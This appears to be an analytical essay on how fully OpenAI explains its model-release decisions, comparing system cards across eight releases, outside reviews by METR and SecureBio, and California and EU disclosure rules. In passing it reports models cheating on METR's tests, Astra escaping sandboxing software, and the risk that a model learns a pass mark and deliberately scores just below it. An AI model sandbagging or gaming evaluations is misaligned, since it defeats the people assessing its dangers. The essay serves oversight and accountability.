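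OpenAI also reserves the right to redact or summarize its "disclosures about results and safeguards" where necessary. Taken literally, this covers test results and descriptions of safeguards, but not the reasoning behind a release. OpenAI could fairly argue that it can't explain a decision without referring to results it has to withhold, but that would justify only gaps in the explanation, not omitting it entirely.

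For High models, OpenAI also commits to publishing a summary of the findings and key metrics from its security audits. The Astra card describes OpenAI's security controls but gives no audit findings. OpenAI's governance framework mentions certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard. Certification shows that an auditor checked OpenAI's security management, but it doesn't show readers what the auditor found.

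### Eight releases compared

The table below leaves out the test scores and looks only at what OpenAI disclosed about its decisions.

| Release | What OpenAI disclosed | What readers still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | The SAG found both models below High in every category | Which of two expert scores was the pass mark on the tacit-knowledge test |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, because its models were getting close | What would have counted as definitive evidence |
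| gpt-oss, August 2025 | The SAG found that even a version fine-tuned for dangerous skills was below High | The pass marks, which OpenAI also kept from METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology, again as a precaution | Whether it had actually crossed the threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI couldn't rule out High in cybersecurity, and the SAG found the safeguards against misuse sufficient | Who decided that safeguards against misalignment weren't required |
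| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The pass marks for all seven biology tests, and how OpenAI weighed a mixed result in cybersecurity | What score would have counted as High in self-improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The pass marks for the current biology tests, and the roles of the SAG and Leadership in approving the safeguards | What the SAG recommended, and how OpenAI weighed its own hacking trials against Irregular's results |
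| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Which tests informed each verdict and which were only informational | Whether an unreleased model had reached High in self-improvement earlier |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a vote or a dissenting opinion from the SAG for any of these releases.

OpenAI has become more open about pass marks, at least in biology, and has sometimes explained where they come from. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a pass mark of 30% for the protein-binding test that the company later retired. OpenAI chose this mark after surveying 20 outside experts and consulting its own specialists. It argued that errors compound over the steps of a biology project, so one unreliable step can hold back the whole project.

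If four steps of a five-step project each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 5% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising the fifth step's success rate to 30% raises the project's to about 20%. Because OpenAI published its argument, a biologist can look for flaws in it. For example, an attacker might be able to repeat the unreliable step cheaply until it works, in which case even a 5% success rate could be dangerous.

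OpenAI also explained why it rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity. The model spent days looking for flaws in browsers and other well-protected software. It found promising ones, but never turned them into a complete working attack. OpenAI counted this as evidence for a High rating and "evidence against classifying it as Critical". It said the model was held back mainly by poor judgment about which leads deserved more work. A later model with better judgment would be an obvious reason to revisit the rating.

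This is a good way to explain a "not crossed" verdict, but OpenAI hasn't used it everywhere. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that its testing "indicates" that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. It described what the models could and couldn't do on each test, but didn't connect those results to a threshold.

OpenAI has sometimes disclosed a deciding factor that readers could not have inferred from the test results. When it previewed the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that the US government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI had also told the government who those partners were.

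In August 2026, OpenAI went further than version 2 required. One day after concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, it announced that conclusion. Its disclosure promise applies to deployments, and it didn't release Astra until almost four weeks after the announcement.

The cards have become easier to use in some ways. OpenAI put its preparedness findings in the tenth section of the Astra card. It moved them to the second section in the GPT-6.2 card, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review. The new card also has a section on threat modelling for self-improvement, the category in which OpenAI had just given its first High rating to a publicly released model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models were also rated Critical in cybersecurity.

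Readers may still need several documents to follow one decision. When OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, it wrote that they had the same safeguards as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and referred readers to the GPT-5.6 card for details. Version 2 allows this, since it lets OpenAI reuse safeguards it has already assessed. But to learn why those safeguards are enough for a newer model, a reader has to combine that model's capability verdict with the earlier card's description of the safeguards.

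OpenAI also revises its cards after publication. It changed the Astra card on three days in September 2026 to correct some health scores, explain the limits of its alignment tests, remove a chart and add other products. It listed these changes in a log at the top of the card, so readers can at least see that the published case has changed.

### The "public summary"

OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The full report also contains details that OpenAI considers "not suitable for public disclosure", such as information that attackers might use. OpenAI says the report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

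Earlier cards were worded differently. In April 2025, OpenAI said the SAG itself had found that o3 and o4-mini were below High, and in February 2026 it said the SAG had found the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient. The Astra wording fits version 2 better, because under that version the SAG only makes recommendations and Leadership decides.

But readers also learn less from it about the SAG. They learn that the group made a recommendation and that Leadership found the safeguards sufficient. The most natural reading is that the two agreed, but the sentence would also be true if the SAG had recommended stronger protections and Leadership had overruled it. Nothing suggests this happened, and OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding that the SAG recommended release.

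OpenAI doesn't mention a Capabilities Report in the capability section of the Astra card, or describe the section as a summary of one. It writes that "we determined" Astra's ratings based on "the findings described here". It doesn't specify whether "we" means the SAG, although under version 2 the SAG decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

If the ratings are based only on the findings in the card, the argument for them is incomplete because it lacks a pass mark for debugging. Readers don't know what other evidence the SAG may have seen. At least some of the evidence seems to come from outside the card. In the biology section, OpenAI mentions earlier laboratory studies of how much its models help people, but doesn't give the results.

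The GPT-5.6 card doesn't describe its capability section as a summary. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a full Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report for any model.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and promised more details of its testing in the system card, which came out with the model two days later. Outsiders therefore could not examine most of the case before the release, even though OpenAI had warned them in August that a Critical model might be coming.

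### Which secrets help keep people safe?

OpenAI says it withholds information for safety, which includes keeping useful details from attackers, and to protect intellectual property. The safety reason clearly applies to some of the omissions from the Astra card. OpenAI didn't name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because people might still be running versions with the same flaws. Astra also escaped from sandboxing software, which OpenAI left unnamed while the flaws were being reported to the developers. Outsiders don't need those names to judge whether Astra is Critical.

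Either reason is much harder to apply to the pass mark for debugging OpenAI's research experiments. If the mark were 85%, an attacker couldn't use that number, and a competitor wouldn't gain much from it without having the experiments.

A better argument for secrecy is that future models might learn the pass mark from their training data. A model could then deliberately score just below it, and OpenAI has found that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. But OpenAI already takes this risk by publishing the pass marks for its biology tests. If it thinks the risk is greater for self-improvement tests, it could publish each mark after retiring the test.

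Publishing a SAG vote, or a statement that two members thought the monitoring was too weak, wouldn't help an attacker. The main drawback would be that members might be less frank in discussions if they expected the press to report their doubts, or if they knew that a public dissent would embarrass the chief executive who appoints them.

The US Federal Reserve has found a way around this. It publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and three weeks later it publishes minutes that describe the arguments, mostly without naming who made them. OpenAI could publish something similar a few weeks after each release. It wouldn't have to name SAG members, because readers mainly need to know whether the group disagreed and about what.

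Residual risk is harder to discuss publicly. If OpenAI wrote that a hijacked Daybreak Blue account was the most likely route to a serious attack, it would be advising attackers. But it could say whether it thought the remaining risk was higher or lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also publish some of the conditions that would make it reconsider, such as a jailbreak that went unfixed for a week.

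OpenAI may also worry that a frank statement of the remaining risk would be cited in a lawsuit or frighten customers. Version 2 might allow it to withhold information for that reason, because intellectual property and safety are given only as examples of reasons to withhold. But an exception that broad could cover almost anything embarrassing, and the promise to publish the reasoning would then mean little.

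### What outsiders with more access can add

An outside reviewer can sometimes see the unpublished evidence and report whether it supports the company's conclusions. For example, Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR read unpublished material and published its own assessment in October 2026.

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low but, unlike Anthropic, it based this more on the limits of what the models could do than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

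Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. METR could correct this without publishing the examples. The case shows why a company's assurance that it has left out only sensitive details isn't enough, since sensitive details can also count against the company's conclusion. It is only one case, though, and doesn't show that OpenAI's redactions are misleading too.

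OpenAI has given outsiders some access of this kind. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider its main measurement reliable. According to OpenAI, METR then relied on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared. METR judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. This judgment was useful evidence against a Critical rating for self-improvement, but it didn't address the High threshold.

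A more recent example is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, three weeks before release, and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. One of its tests asks a model for help getting round the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

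The filters would still have caught these requests, since every version with the full production safeguards refused them throughout testing. But one layer of protection was much weaker than in GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, so the public can see that an outside test led to a change.

SecureBio tested the model and its safeguards but did not assess OpenAI's argument for releasing it. OpenAI could go further by letting an outside group read a full Safeguards Report and publish any disagreements. There is no public sign that OpenAI has done this for any model.

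### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before they deploy a new frontier model, a transparency report. According to a summary by TensorFeed, the report covers the model's uses and restrictions, summarizes the assessment of catastrophic risk, and describes the role of outside evaluators. A developer can apparently comply without explaining how its leaders decided to deploy the model.

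The act lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the full version for five years. OpenAI could do the same for its Safeguards Reports. Readers would learn more from a list of the missing parts, with a reason for each, than from the general explanation in the Astra card.

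Some information goes to the state of California and not directly to the public. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries partly fill a gap left by the system cards, which OpenAI publishes only when it releases something.

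The European Union relies more on officials. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires technical documentation for EU officials to review, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Under the code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must include the developer's justification for accepting the risks, the conditions that would undermine this justification, and a description of how the developer decided to go ahead. This is much of what is missing from OpenAI's system cards. But developers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

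OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both sets of rules, says that the company records its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", called a transparency report in California. OpenAI also publishes details in system cards or elsewhere.

OpenAI doesn't explain how one document can meet both California's requirements, which include publication, and the EU's, which mostly don't. Presumably the public gets the system card or something like it, and the EU's AI Office gets a fuller version. The governance framework is itself a public summary of a longer document that OpenAI prepared for the EU.

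OpenAI also commits to updating a model report if it has reasonable grounds to think its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident. This applies only to models covered by the EU's act. For its most capable models, OpenAI will consider an update every six months, even without such grounds. The six-month check may rarely matter, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within about four months of one another. OpenAI can also skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

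Unlike version 2, the framework sets a deadline for publishing important changes to its own rules. OpenAI will first show the changes to its board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks in the EU. It will then publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI's written justification for accepting the remaining risk of a release can draw on the SAG's recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish that justification. EU officials may therefore be able to read why OpenAI accepted the risk from Astra, while the public has to infer the reasons from the system card.
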